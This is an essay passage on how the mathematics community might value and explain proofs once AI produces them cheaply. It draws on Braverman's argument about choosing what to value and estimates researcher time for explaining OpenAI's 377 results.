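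The Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, offers an answer that doesn't depend on AI's limitations. He argues that most true theorems have no direct practical use and matter only because people value them, so deciding what to value is part of a mathematician's job. People shouldn't be embarrassed to change their minds about this when proofs become easy to produce. If someone discovered how to make gold and its price collapsed the same day, nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating. Braverman also thinks society needs many mathematically trained people to stay in charge of its machines.

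This lets the community reward explanation, but also stop caring about it. Braverman mentions people who treat mathematics as a competitive sport, and would let them argue their case alongside those who want understanding. De Toffoli and Duede could not accept a vote that opaque proofs are enough, because they think understanding is part of what makes something a solution.

If mathematicians decided to reward explanation, they would have a fair amount of time for it. Braverman estimates that the US academic research community has roughly 8,000 people. If each of them spent one month a year explaining OpenAI's 377 results, each result would get about 21 months of work. Only a few specialists could follow any particular proof at first, so much of that time would go into learning the background.
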